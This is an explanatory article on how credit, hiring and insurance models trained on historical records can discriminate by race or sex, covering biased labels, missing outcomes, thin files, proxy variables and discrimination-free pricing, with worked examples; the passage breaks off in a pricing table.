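# Discrimination by credit, hiring and insurance models trained on historical data, and how it is detected

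## What the models decide and what the law calls discrimination

Lenders, employers and insurers use statistical models to decide who gets a loan, an interview or a policy, and how much to charge for loans and policies. They fit these models to records of past borrowers, job candidates and policyholders. The models can disadvantage people because of a protected attribute, which is a trait such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination. This can happen even when the firm never enters the trait into the model.

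Credit, hiring and insurance models are built and used in mostly the same way. An analyst collects past records and picks the outcome to predict, called the label, such as whether a borrower defaulted, whether an employer shortlisted a candidate, or how much a policyholder's claims cost. Other items in the record, such as income or years of experience, are the input variables. A fitting procedure then finds the weights on the inputs that best reproduce the labels. The fitted model gives each new applicant a numerical score. The firm either compares the score with a cut-off, the value at which its decision changes, or turns it into a price.

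Suppose a 34-year-old woman rents her home, has worked for the same employer for three years and drives a small car. She applies for a credit card, then a sales job, then car insurance.

### A loan application

*Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter that the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a US bank regulator, wrote for its examiners in 2007, describes the usual scoring method for credit cards. The bank draws a sample of old cases, normally at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applications. The analyst starts with the items on application forms and credit reports, which may number in the hundreds, and keeps the few that best separate good accounts from bad. Common choices are past repayment, current debt, time at the present address, time with the current employer and type of residence. Each possible answer, such as renting or three years in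 the same job, earns a set number of points, and the total is the applicant's score. The FDIC expects banks to leave out anything the law prohibits, such as race.

Defining a bad account takes judgement. For the *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), US Federal Reserve staff built their own credit score from a national sample of 301,536 credit records, with 312 candidate variables. They took the records as they stood in June 2003 and checked them again 18 months later. A person counted as bad if any one account had gone 90 days overdue or had ended in bankruptcy, repossession, a write-off or collection. A person counted as good if every account was clean, apart from one delay of up to 30 days. Staff left out the people in between, such as those 60 days late, and those with too little credit history to score, and fitted the model to the remaining 200,437. With a 24-month window,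 which they thought was more common in the industry, some of the people counted as good would have counted as bad.

A lower cut-off brings in more customers and more losses, and the bank chooses the balance it wants. Some banks set a band of scores instead of a single value, and staff review the applicants who fall inside it. Fannie Mae, the government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from US lenders, used to require a credit score of at least 620 from a borrower applying alone through its automated underwriting system. According to its *Desktop Underwriter/Desktop Originator Release Notes* (2025), for new cases from 16 November 2025 it replaced that minimum with a standard based on the system's own assessment of credit risk factors.

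### A résumé screen

In hiring, the label is often an earlier human decision, such as whether a recruiter called the candidate back. A model fitted to such labels reproduces their patterns, whether or not those patterns make sense. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004), in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable than Lakisha and Jamal?*, in effect built a small résumé screen as a side step in an experiment. They sent out fictitious résumés and recorded which ones drew a callback. They then fitted a model to a random third of them, with inputs such as experience, gaps in employment, honours and special skills, and used it to rank the other two thirds by predicted callback. They split the ranked résumés at the median into "high" and "low" groups. Some of the weights estimated on their full sample were odd, with gaps in employment raising the predicted chance of a callback and computer skills lowering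 it.

An employer can now screen candidates with a language model without fitting a model to its own past records. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) gave general-purpose language models a job posting and a candidate's profile, and instructed them to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to offer the candidate a phone screen. In this set-up, the historical data are the texts on which a developer trained the language model, and the employer receives a decision instead of a score.

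### An insurance quote

For car insurance, the label is the number of claims, the cost of each claim or the total loss over a year. *A Fair Pricing Model via Adversarial Learning* (2022) lists the car's power, the address, and the driver's age and gender as typical inputs, chosen because they are easy to obtain and may correlate with the risk. The insurer may use a cut-off to refuse some applicants, but it quotes most of them a price. The price starts from the expected cost of the applicant's claims, and the insurer adds its expenses and margin.

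Nobody can tell whether a particular driver will crash next year, so the insurer estimates the average risk of people who resemble her on the model's inputs. Her quote therefore depends on which inputs the insurer chose.

### Base rates

A base rate is the share of a group that has the outcome being predicted. In US credit data, base rates differ widely by race. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for over 25 million people. By age 30, 73% of Black people had a debt 90 or more days overdue on their credit report, against 50% of Hispanic, 36% of white and 20% of Asian people. Credit score formulas cannot use race, but average scores in 2020 still differed by race, at 621 for Black, 670 for Hispanic, 719 for white and 746 for Asian people.

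Bakker and colleagues estimated that income explained at most 19% of the gaps in late payment, and income and wealth together up to 33%. The late debts were most often unpaid phone, television and utility bills, not loans. A gap in base rates therefore describes recorded outcomes, and establishing its causes takes separate evidence. The gap alone also does not establish that a lender has discriminated in the legal sense.

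### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

Disparate treatment, one of two forms of discrimination that US law distinguishes, means deciding on the basis of a protected attribute. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022), in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers*, cite a 2019 case that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that enforces laws against job discrimination, brought against Sactacular Holdings, a chain of adult shops. Employees at two separate stores had told a male applicant that the company did not consider men for sales posts. Even without hostility, an employer who favours one group because of a belief about average productivity is also treating people differently by group, and a court can infer the motive from the difference in treatment.

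Disparate impact occurs when a neutral rule harms one group more than another without sufficient justification. In another 2019 case, the commission sued Schuster, a trucking company, alleging that the physical abilities test it gave all job applicants had a disparate impact on women. A credit score cut-off also applies one rule to everybody and may produce very different approval rates for different groups. A common warning sign is an approval rate below four-fifths of the comparison group's.

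The main statutes are Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 for employment, the Fair Housing Act of 1968 for housing and mortgages, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 for credit in general. Courts have applied both disparate treatment and disparate impact under all three, although the federal consumer-finance regulator recently dropped disparate impact from its credit rules.

Lenders check a model's inputs to prevent disparate treatment and its outputs for disparate impact, according to *The Fair Lending Model* (Black, Bogen and colleagues, 2026), which draws on interviews with 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and vendors. Staff review the input variables one by one. Some firms keep lists in which red variables are off limits, yellow ones need further analysis and green ones have a clear link to creditworthiness. A variable can end up on the wrong list because it is a proxy,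 a permitted variable that carries information about a protected attribute. Staff usually review outputs only for the models that affect customers most directly, such as those for approval and pricing.

### Why insurance is a separate case

Insurers deliberately charge people different prices. In insurance theory, a premium is actuarially fair if it equals the policyholder's expected loss, an idea that *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces to the economist Kenneth Arrow in 1963. Competition also pushes insurers to set prices by risk. *The Fairness of Machine Learning in Insurance* (Barry and Charpentier, 2022) explains that if one insurer offers low-risk customers a lower price, it attracts them, and rivals that still charge everyone the average are left with higher-risk customers and lose money.

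The opposing idea is solidarity, under which people share costs that they could not help. In an invented example, half of an insurer's drivers are men, and among drivers with the same car, address and record, men cost the insurer 600 a year on average and women 300. Actuarially fair premiums are 600 and 300. A common premium of 450 brings in the same total, with women paying 150 more than their expected cost and men 150 less. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, treat these as the two ends of a scale. Their proposed rule for the points between requires the lowest premium within a class of otherwise similar people to be at least a set fraction of the highest. With a fraction of 0.8, premiums of 500 for men and 400 for women would comply and still cover the claims. They also cite survey evidence that the public tends to accept some such subsidy as long as prices broadly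 follow risk.

The dispute in insurance is over which price differences are justified, and it is much older than machine learning. In 1884, Massachusetts forbade life insurers to charge Black and white customers different premiums. Frederick Hoffman, supported by the insurer Prudential, responded in 1896 with a book on the higher mortality of Black Americans. He argued that equal rates would be inequitable, so the only way to comply was not to insure Black people at all. Barry and Charpentier point out that Hoffman attributed the correlation between race and mortality to an innate racial cause, where others would have looked for social and environmental causes.

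Later arguments were also about causes. In US lawsuits of the 1980s, plaintiffs argued that women's motor claims cost less because women drove fewer miles, so insurers should base premiums on mileage instead of sex. Credit history raised a similar question from the 1990s on. Scores based on it do predict insurance losses, and insurers attributed this link to careful habits. Critics replied that the scores predicted who would file a claim after an accident, not who would have one, and that insurers were in effect charging people for being poor. A 2011 European judgment against sex-based premiums relied on a different argument, that sex, like race, is a characteristic over which the insured person has no influence.

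Claims data can show that a price does not match the risk. They are less useful for deciding whether a variable causes losses or is only correlated with them, and they cannot settle whether people should pay for a risk they did not choose. Actuarial fairness is also hard to verify for any one customer, because insurers can observe the claims a person makes but not that person's expected loss.

### The human decisions behind the data

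Hiring models replace or imitate human screeners, and two large field experiments have measured how human-run hiring treats race. Between July 2001 and May 2002, Bertrand and Mullainathan sent nearly 5,000 fictitious résumés in response to more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements in Boston and Chicago. For most advertisements, they sent two stronger résumés and two weaker ones. In each pair, they randomly gave one résumé a distinctively white name, such as Emily Walsh, and the other a distinctively Black name, such as Lakisha Washington. Résumés with white names received callbacks 9.65% of the time and those with Black names 6.45%, a gap of 3.2 percentage points. About eight more years of experience on a résumé raised the callback rate by the same amount.

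A stronger résumé raised the callback rate for white names from 8.5% to nearly 11%, but for Black names only from 6.2% to 6.7%, an increase that could be due to chance. Bertrand and Mullainathan acknowledge the experiment's limits. It measured callbacks, not job offers or wages, and covered only jobs advertised in newspapers. It also signalled race through names, which some employers may not have noticed, and many Black Americans do not have distinctively Black names.

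Kline and colleagues repeated the experiment on a much larger scale from 2019 into 2021, sending 83,643 applications to 108 of the largest US employers. They aimed for 125 entry-level vacancies per firm, each in a different county, and sent up to eight applications per vacancy. Employers contacted 25.1% of applicants with white names within 30 days and 23.0% of those with Black names, a gap of 2.1 points after adjustment for other features of the applications. The contact rate was therefore about 9% higher for white names, compared with 50% higher in the earlier experiment. Kline and colleagues suggest that very large firms may discriminate less. The overall contact rate was also much higher, which makes the relative gap smaller even when the gap in points is similar.

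The gaps varied widely between firms. The fifth of firms with the widest gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost, and the statistical evidence was strong enough to single out 23 companies. The average gap between men and women was about zero because some firms favoured men and others favoured women. A model trained on one employer's decisions could therefore learn a bias that a model trained on another's would not. Software probably did not cause these differences, since the gaps varied little with the outside vendor that ran a firm's hiring website. The gaps were smaller at firms where callbacks came from a few central phone numbers.

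The record of human decisions in lending and insurance includes redlining, the refusal to serve whole districts because of who lived there. According to Barry and Charpentier, once the law barred race as a factor, insurers and other financial firms drew boundaries around areas by racial composition instead. A 1960s survey for the federal government found that many institutions refused to serve mainly Black areas, and that services and infrastructure in some cities had deteriorated as a result.

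A lender that redlines a district and makes no loans there gathers no repayment histories from it. The Federal Reserve found in its 2003 sample that Black people and residents of areas with larger minority populations were less likely to have a credit score, though it did not test whether redlining was the reason. Missing credit reports now seem to be a smaller part of the problem. Bakker and colleagues found that about 91% of Americans have a credit report by age 30, with little difference by race, and that the gaps are in what the reports contain. Childhood surroundings also matter, explaining at least half of the differences in late payment between home towns, although this evidence is about place in general, not redlined districts in particular.

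Congress responded to the practice with the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, which made lenders publish data on their mortgages, and the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which obliged banks to serve low- and moderate-income neighbourhoods. Regulators and plaintiffs still use the mortgage data to look for discrimination.

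## Flaws in historical records: biased labels, missing outcomes and thin files

A model fitted to past decisions can go wrong because the label records a biased judgement, the outcome is missing for everyone the firm turned away, or some people's files contain too little information. More data and better fitting methods help with only some of these flaws.

### Biased labels

Suppose managers at a firm shortlisted 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally able women, and nothing on the résumés except the applicant's sex influenced them. An analyst fits a model to the label "was shortlisted". If the inputs reveal each applicant's sex, the model learns a chance of 0.30 for men and 0.20 for women. The analyst then tests the model on past decisions that were not used to fit it. The managers shortlisted about 30% of the men and 20% of the women in that batch too, so the model looks accurate. The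 test doesn't reveal the bias because it compares the predictions with labels that are biased in the same way.

A cut-off can make the gap much wider. If the cut-off were 0.25, the firm would advance every man and no women, even though its managers had shortlisted women at two thirds of the men's rate.

If the inputs contain no information about sex, the model predicts 0.25 for everybody and the gap disappears. Real inputs usually contain partial information about sex. If 400 of the women, and none of the men, mention a women's organisation on their résumés, and nothing else indicates anyone's sex, the model predicts 0.20 for those 400 women and about 0.26 for the other 1,600 people. The average gap between men and women shrinks from 10 percentage points to 2.5, but it falls entirely on the women who mentioned the organisation, because the other women get the same prediction as the men.

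Amazon built and abandoned a recruiting tool that behaved in a similar way. Five people familiar with the project told Reuters that a team had been working since 2014 on programs to rate job candidates from one to five stars (Dastin, 2018, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*). The team created 500 models for particular jobs and locations, and trained them on résumés that Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men. The models used some 50,000 terms from these résumés. They gave little weight to skills that most applicants listed, such as programming, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' résumés, such as "executed" and "captured". They marked down résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges.

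By 2015, Amazon had realised that its recruiting tool did not rate men and women neutrally for technical jobs. It edited the programs to treat particular terms neutrally, but the models could still have found other ways to sort candidates by sex. The tool also recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, with almost random results. Amazon disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Dastin's sources said that recruiters looked at the recommendations but never relied solely on them, while Amazon said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates.

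Dastin did not report which outcome the models predicted, so it is unclear whether biased labels caused the penalty for "women's". If the models predicted past hiring decisions, the preferences of Amazon's managers could have produced the penalty. If the models instead rated candidates by their resemblance to earlier applicants, a mostly male pool could have produced it, even if the managers had treated men and women alike.

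*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025) provides better evidence on what happens when a model imitates recruiters. It studied 88,666 applications for jobs in business and data analysis at a large US company, where recruiters read the résumés and rejected about 95% of applicants without an interview. Li and colleagues fitted one model to the recruiters' decisions about whom to interview. The model predicted those decisions fairly well, ranking an applicant who got an interview above one who did not 77% of the time.

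Among the people the company interviewed, however, those who scored higher on the model that imitated its recruiters were no more likely to be hired, and if anything slightly less likely. Li and colleagues trained a second model to predict which interviewees the company hired, then compared the candidates that each model ranked in its top half. The company had hired 7.5% of those ranked there only by the first model and 16.7% of those ranked there only by the second.

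Some vendors train their models on recruiters' decisions, which gives them a label for every applicant. Others predict hiring but count every applicant who wasn't interviewed as a failure. Li and colleagues avoided both methods because a recruiter's decision is not the same as the applicant's quality, and they cite earlier work that found such labels more biased against racial minorities.

The label Li and colleagues used, whether a person was hired after an interview, may also be biased, because managers make that decision. The researchers had performance ratings for only 180 of the people hired. Those scored highly by the model that imitated recruiters were less likely to get a top rating, but the group is small and may not be typical. Ratings are also managers' opinions, so using them as the label would not necessarily solve the problem.

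### Human bias in repayment data

Lenders are in a better position, because they can use repayment as the label instead of a loan officer's decision. But the officer's bias can still reach the model, because the lender sees repayment only on loans the officer approved.

*Uncovering the Source of Machine Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) measured how much of this bias a model picks up, using 311,200 applications to an Asian company that makes loans of about $450. The company's staff decided on applications without algorithms and approved 44%. For one month, the company approved every applicant. Such data are rare and valuable because they show whether people the staff would normally have rejected repaid their loans.

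The staff favoured women. Hu and colleagues built a mathematical model of the decisions to separate two kinds of bias, a preference for lending to women whatever their record and a belief that men were worse risks. The belief had less effect once a borrower had a repayment record with the company. Among people from the special month who repaid, they estimated that the staff would have approved women at a rate 9.7 percentage points higher than men.

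A machine-learning model trained on the loans the staff approved had a smaller gap, of 7.5 points. When Hu and colleagues instead trained the model on a simulation of the loans unbiased staff would have approved, the gap fell to 5.6 points. By this estimate, staff bias accounted for only about a quarter of the model's gap. Women on the platform were generally better at repaying, which may explain part of the rest.

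Nearly all of the improvement was for new customers, whose gap fell from 6.9 to 4.0 points. The gap for repeat customers stayed at about 2 points. The company already knew how they had repaid earlier loans, so a general belief about men or women could affect the result less. *Human-Algorithmic Bias* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the later version of the study, also concludes that ordinary models can reduce human bias and that cleaning the training data helps further.

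These results depend on simulations. Hu and colleagues had no observations of unbiased staff, and they had to estimate repayment for applicants who never received loans by matching them to similar people from the month when the company approved everyone. The study also covers only one company and a bias in favour of women, so it does not show that models would reduce a bias against a racial minority by the same amount.

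### Missing outcomes

Past decisions determine which applicants have known outcomes, so those applicants are not a random sample of everyone who applied. Researchers call this problem selective labels.

Missing outcomes matter most when the decision-maker knew something that is not in the data. Li and colleagues give the example of 50 theatre graduates who apply for a job, of whom recruiters interview the five who seem best for reasons that the database does not record. A model trained on those five will overrate the other 45. Missing outcomes can therefore make a model overrate a group that recruiters treated strictly. Similarly, if a bank approved only the very safest applicants from a minority, the minority borrowers in its records would look safer than later minority applicants.

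Lenders try to fill in the missing outcomes with methods called reject inference. The simplest method counts every rejected applicant as a bad risk, which builds the old decisions into the label. A better one gives extra weight to approved applicants whose records resemble those of rejected applicants. If the lender approved one in twenty people with a certain kind of record, each approved person counts as twenty. This only works if the lender approved at least some people with every kind of record, and if its loan officers did not rely on important information that is missing from the data.

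Outside information can also help fill in missing outcomes. Blattner and Nelson (2021), in *How Costly is Noise?*, used records of how people handled other debts, such as car loans, to estimate whether those turned down for a mortgage would have repaid one. Among people who did get a mortgage, defaults on other loans were closely related to defaults on the mortgage. The method cannot cover people who have no other loans.

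Li and colleagues tested whether a company's recruiters relied on unrecorded information. The company assigned applications to recruiters at random, and some recruiters picked a much larger share of applicants than others. If recruiters were good at spotting talent that the database missed, the strict ones should have picked better candidates. But the company was no more likely to hire their picks than those of lenient recruiters. This makes it more plausible to fill in missing outcomes from similar applicants, at least at this company.

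### Feedback loops

Rejecting people also prevents a lender from discovering its mistakes. Suppose that 90% of the people in a certain district would repay a loan. A bank makes ten loans there, and three of the borrowers default. Three or more defaults would happen by bad luck about 7% of the time. The bank now estimates the risk of default at 30%, but it lends only when the risk is below 15%, so it stops lending in the district. It then gets no new repayment records from there and has no reason to change its estimate.

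In another district, the first ten borrowers might do unusually well. The bank would keep lending there, see some defaults and correct its estimate. So an estimate that is too pessimistic tends to last longer than one that is too optimistic. Groups with few past loans are at greater risk of being misjudged this way, because a small sample is more likely to give a misleading result.

Blattner and Nelson suggest that something similar happens with credit reports. People who have trouble getting credit end up with less on their reports, which makes them harder for lenders to assess later. Blattner and Nelson call this "credit score hysteresis", after a theory about why unemployment persists.

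Credit scores are persistent. Bakker and colleagues divided people aged 23 to 30 in 2008 into fifths by credit score. The gap between the second and fourth fifths was 134 points in 2008 and still 122 points in 2020. A feedback loop could produce this pattern, but so could lasting differences in how people manage their bills. Bakker and colleagues also found that people of different races opened their first accounts at similar rates, and that late payments were the main cause of the early gaps in scores. Unequal access at the start therefore does not seem to explain most of the racial gap.

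### Exploration

One way out of a feedback loop is to accept some applicants partly to learn about them. Li and colleagues tested this idea with a method that they call exploration. The usual kind of model picks the applicants with the highest predicted chance of being hired after an interview. The exploration model adds a bonus for uncertainty:

score = predicted chance of being hired + 1.96 × uncertainty

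The model is less certain about applicants whose combination of characteristics is rare in the training data. Each applicant's score is the predicted chance plus a bonus of about twice the uncertainty. An applicant with a predicted chance of 0.12 and an uncertainty of 0.02 scores about 0.16. Another with a predicted chance of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.07 scores about 0.24 and gets the interview. If many people like the second applicant turn out badly, the model lowers its prediction for them and the bonus shrinks.

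Li and colleagues trained both models on applications from 2016 and 2017, then tested them in a simulation using the records of nearly 40,000 applications from January 2018 to April 2019. Each model picked as many people as the recruiters had interviewed, and the researchers updated it after every 100 applicants. About 13% of the applicants in this period were Black or Hispanic, and 34% were women.

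| Who picks | Black or Hispanic share of interviews | Women's share of interviews | Hired per 100 interviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10 |
| Usual model | 4.2% | 41% | 32 (estimate) |
| Exploration model | 24.3% | 38% | 27 (estimate) |

Both models did much better than the recruiters at finding people the company would hire. But the usual model cut the Black and Hispanic share of interviews by more than half, while the exploration model more than doubled it. The usual model was slightly better at finding successful candidates over the whole period, perhaps because exploration worsens results in the short run. The estimates were too noisy to show a clear difference between the two models over time, and by the end the models performed about equally well.

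The hiring figures for the models are estimates because many of the applicants they selected were never interviewed. Li and colleagues inferred their outcomes from those of similar applicants who were. They also looked at borderline candidates, who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter happened to read their application. Among these, the company hired about 8.5% of those with high scores from the exploration model and 6.3% of those with low scores. The high scorers were also more likely to be Black or Hispanic. This supports the main result, although the difference in hiring is much smaller than the one in the table.

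Part of the effect came from giving the model each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. This let it give a larger bonus to members of a rare group, which could count as disparate treatment. Without that information, the exploration model gave 14% of interviews to Black and Hispanic applicants, which was still more than the recruiters gave them and close to their share of applicants. The quality of the candidates fell slightly.

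Li and colleagues also tried the usual model with a quota that matched the applicant pool. The company would have hired only about 10% of the people the model picked, no better than the rate for the recruiters' picks. They think this happened because the quota applied to each batch of 100 applicants, so the model had to pick a certain number from each group even when a batch had no strong candidates from it.

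The simulation provides weaker evidence about whether the models learned. A model could learn only from applicants whom it picked and the recruiters had also interviewed, so it missed the outcomes of many of the unusual people it chose. Over the 16 months, Li and colleagues saw no clear sign that either model improved. If Black and Hispanic applicants had turned out to be weaker than the model predicted, their share of the people picked by exploration should have fallen, but it did not. Exploration would also cost a lender more than an employer, because a bad loan usually loses more money than a wasted interview.

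### Thin files

A young person with one credit card has a thin file, meaning a credit report with few accounts or a short history. Immigrants to the United States usually start with no file, because American credit bureaus generally cannot see their foreign records. Even if every entry in a thin file is correct, a score based on it predicts repayment less reliably.

Unreliable scores can produce different approval rates for two groups that are equally good at repaying. Suppose true quality has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and each person's score is their true quality plus random noise. Reliability, the share of the variance in scores that comes from true quality, is 0.8 in group A and 0.5 in group B.

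A sensible lender gives less weight to an unreliable score. The best prediction of a person's quality is the score multiplied by its reliability, so a score of 2 becomes a prediction of 1.6 in group A but only 1.0 in group B. Predictions also cluster more closely around the average in group B, where their standard deviation, the square root of the reliability, is 0.71, compared with 0.89 in group A.

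If the lender approves people with a predicted quality above 1, about 13.2% of group A and 7.9% of group B are approved. With perfect information, 15.9% of each group would be approved. The best applicants in group B lose the most. Someone with a true quality of 2 has a 93% chance of approval in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

A lower cut-off reverses the result. If the lender approves everyone with a predicted quality above −1, about 86.8% of group A and 92.1% of group B pass. Noise now helps group B, because the lender has trouble identifying that group's worst risks. Someone with a true quality of −2 has a 7% chance of approval in group A and a 50% chance in group B. Average applicants in group B are still slightly worse off, with a 2.3% chance of rejection compared with 0.6% in group A.

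All of this assumes that the lender adjusts for the noise. If it applied a cut-off of 1 to the raw scores, 18.6% of group A and 24.0% of group B would pass, because noise also gives more people very high scores. Whether noisy data reduce a group's approval rate therefore depends on the cut-off and how the lender uses the score.

### How noisy credit scores are

Blattner and Nelson measured this noise in the US mortgage market. They linked the credit reports of 50 million people to property records and to marketing data with details such as income. They then checked how well mortgage applicants' credit scores at the time of application predicted later defaults. They used VantageScore 3.0, a competitor of the better-known FICO score.

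The study used the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that the score correctly ranks a person who will default against one who will not. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 is perfect. The AUC was 7% to 9% lower for minority or low-income applicants than for others. For example, a 7% reduction would lower an AUC of 0.80 to about 0.74.

Blattner and Nelson trained separate models for each group, gave disadvantaged groups more weight and tried advanced machine-learning methods with hundreds of inputs, but none of this narrowed the gap in accuracy between groups by much. About half of the gap came from differences in the credit reports, such as fewer loans, shorter histories, past defaults and less variety in the types of loan. The rest was mostly among people with no defaults on their reports. Blattner and Nelson think that differences in how defaults are reported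 may be part of the reason, and that default may also be harder to predict in some groups.

To estimate the effect on approvals, they built an economic model of a mortgage lender that sees a credit score and some other information. To learn how borderline applicants would repay, they used the fact that banks lend more freely just before an inspection under the Community Reinvestment Act, so some people get a loan who would otherwise have just missed out. In this model, the noise in credit scores had a standard deviation 2.2 times as large for minority applicants as for others.

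In a simulation that changes only the precision of the scores, giving everyone equally precise scores cuts the gaps in approval rates by up to half. Nearly half of the extra approvals for minority applicants go to people whom it already made economic sense to approve. The simulation assumes that the lender knows how precise the scores are for each group and adjusts for this, as in the example of groups A and B. A real lender may not know, and the law may prevent it from adjusting by race.

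### Scores that underestimate risk

Besides being noisy, a score can be wrong on average for a group. A score is calibrated if people given the same predicted risk turn out to have that risk, whatever their group. Bakker and colleagues tested this with VantageScore 4.0, a later version of the score that Blattner and Nelson used. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell at least 90 days behind on a debt over the next four years, compared with 47% of white people and 39% of Asian people. The score therefore underestimated the risk for Black borrowers relative to white borrowers.

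The same was true of people from poor families. At a score of 650, 54% of people with parents in the lowest fifth by income fell behind, compared with 43% of those with parents in the highest fifth. The errors were largest for people in their early and middle twenties, when credit reports contain the least history. They shrank with age but did not disappear.

In one sense, this conflicts with the idea that credit scores are biased against Black borrowers, because a lender that corrected the error would lower the scores of Black applicants and, with the same cut-off, approve fewer of them. Coots, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Bias in Lending*, also found in data from an online lender that a model without access to race underestimated the risk of Black borrowers.

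But Bakker and colleagues also compared people who later had the same repayment outcome, and Black people still had lower scores. Scores can be too high for a group on average and still be low for many of its members who will repay.

Limited information can cause both errors. Suppose that two groups differ in average quality by 0.5, that scores have a reliability of 0.5 within each group, and that the lender uses one formula for everyone. Among people with the same score, those from the group with the higher average will then have a true quality 0.25 higher on average, because the score captures only part of the difference between the groups. With a reliability of 0.8, the difference would be 0.1.

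VantageScore Solutions, which produces the VantageScore credit score, tested the score in 2022 and found no racial bias of this kind. It did not have each person's race, so it used the racial make-up of their zip code instead. Bakker and colleagues got the same result with zip codes but found a clear gap with census data on individuals. The individual data are better evidence because most zip codes contain people of more than one race, so zip code averages hide some of the difference.

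Blattner and Nelson did not find the error among mortgage applicants, perhaps because these applicants have decided to buy a home and think they have a chance of getting a loan. Bakker and colleagues studied the general population, which includes many people who would never apply.

Bakker and colleagues checked the scores against later entries on people's credit reports, many of which were for unpaid phone and utility bills. If companies are quicker to report some groups than others, these entries are a biased label, which would affect both the scores and the test. To find out whether its own score is calibrated for mortgages, a bank would need to check it against mortgage payments.

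## How a model tracks race or sex without being told them

A model can treat groups differently even if its records are accurate and the analyst has deleted the protected attribute. This happens when group membership helps to predict the label and the remaining inputs help to predict group membership. Training sets the weights to minimize prediction error, so it gives those inputs extra weight for what they reveal about group membership, even if nobody intends it.

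Suppose that a home insurer has equal numbers of customers in two postcodes. Group B makes up 80% of postcode 1 and 20% of postcode 2, and everyone else belongs to group A. The expected yearly costs are:

| | Group A | Group B | Average for the postcode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postcode 1 | 400 | 500 | 480 |
| Postcode 2 | 300 | 400 | 320 |

Living in postcode 1 adds 100 to the expected cost for either group, and members of group B cost 100 more than members of group A in the same postcode. If the insurer removes group membership from the data and fits a model to postcode alone, the model sets each price at the postcode's average cost, which is 480 in postcode 1 and 320 in postcode 2. Of the 160 difference, 100 is the effect of the postcode itself, and 60 arises because group B makes up a larger share of residents in postcode 1.

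### The omitted-variable result

Statisticians call this effect omitted-variable bias. Let y be the cost, let x be 1 in postcode 1 and 0 in postcode 2, and let g be 1 for group B and 0 for group A. In a linear model,

y = a + bx + cg + e

where b is the effect of the permitted variable, c is the effect of the group, and e is chance variation unrelated to either. In the example, a is 300 and both b and c are 100.

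An analyst who leaves out g and fits a straight line to x by least squares gets a slope of Cov(x, y) / Var(x), the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x. Replacing y with the right-hand side of the equation splits the covariance into four parts. The parts for a and e are zero, because a never changes and e is unrelated to x. The other two give

slope = b + c × Cov(x, g) / Var(x)

The covariance equals the correlation r between x and g multiplied by their standard deviations, so

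slope = b + c × r × (standard deviation of g / standard deviation of x)

In the example, r is 0.6 and both standard deviations are 0.5, so the slope is 100 + 100 × 0.6 = 160, which is the difference between the two prices.

The coefficient on the permitted variable includes part of the group effect, in proportion to the correlation between the variable and the group. It includes none if the group has no effect of its own or is uncorrelated with the variable. If group B lived mostly in the cheaper postcode, with a correlation of −0.6, the shift would go the other way and the slope would be only 40. Collecting more data only makes the estimate of the wrong slope more precise. An auditor who knows each customer's group can add it to the model and see how far the other coefficients move.

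Many proxies also predict the label in their own right. *Discrimination-Free Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) compares two possible inputs for health insurance. In some parts of the world, native language is closely related to race but has little direct effect on claims, so nearly all of its weight in a model would come from its link to race. Diabetes is more common in some ethnic groups and also raises medical costs. Deleting diabetes would remove the proxy, but the insurer would lose real information about risk.

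### Many weak proxies

With several inputs, the linear model's prediction becomes

a + (the inputs' own effects) + c × (the best estimate of g from all the inputs together)

In postcode 1, the best estimate of g is 0.8, the share of residents in group B, so the prediction is 300 + 100 + 80 = 480. Group membership therefore affects the price to the extent that it can be predicted from all the inputs together, even if each input alone is a very weak predictor.

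Suppose a lender has a list of yes-or-no facts about each applicant, such as whether they shop at a certain store. For each fact, the answer is yes for 60% of group B and 40% of group A. The groups are equally large, and within each group the facts are unrelated. A guess at someone's group based on one fact is right 60% of the time. A guess based on the majority of 25 facts is right about 85% of the time, and with 101 facts it is right about 98% of the time. Each yes multiplies the odds that the person belongs to group B by 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. For someone with 16 yeses and 9 noes, the odds are therefore about 17 to 1, a probability of 94%.

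Real inputs overlap, so each additional one usually reveals less than in this example. But a lender that reviews its inputs one by one could still approve all 25 facts as harmless, and removing any one of them would hardly change how well the rest identify the group.

### The discrimination-free premium

Lindholm and colleagues proposed a way to keep a useful input such as diabetes or postcode without letting it stand in for the group. They start with the best-estimate price, which is the expected cost given both the permitted inputs and the protected attribute. The usual price with the attribute deleted, which they call the unawareness price, is an average of the best-estimate prices. The weights in that average are the shares of each group among people with the same permitted inputs:

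unawareness price in postcode 1 = 0.2 × 400 + 0.8 × 500 = 480

The proxy effect comes from these weights, since they change with the postcode. Lindholm and colleagues replace them with a single set of weights for everyone, normally each group's share of all customers. In the example, each group makes up half of the customers:

discrimination-free price in postcode 1 = 0.5 × 400 + 0.5 × 500 = 450

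discrimination-free price in postcode 2 = 0.5 × 300 + 0.5 × 400 = 350

The difference is now 100, which is the effect of the postcode itself. The two kinds of price are the same when the group has no effect on cost beyond what the permitted inputs explain.

The average premiums of the two groups come closer together but do not become equal:

| Pricing rule | Postcode 1 | Postcode 2 | Average paid by group A | Average paid by group B |
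|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best estimate | 400 or 500 | 300 or 400 | 320 | 480 |
| Unawareness | 480 | 320 | 352 | 448 |
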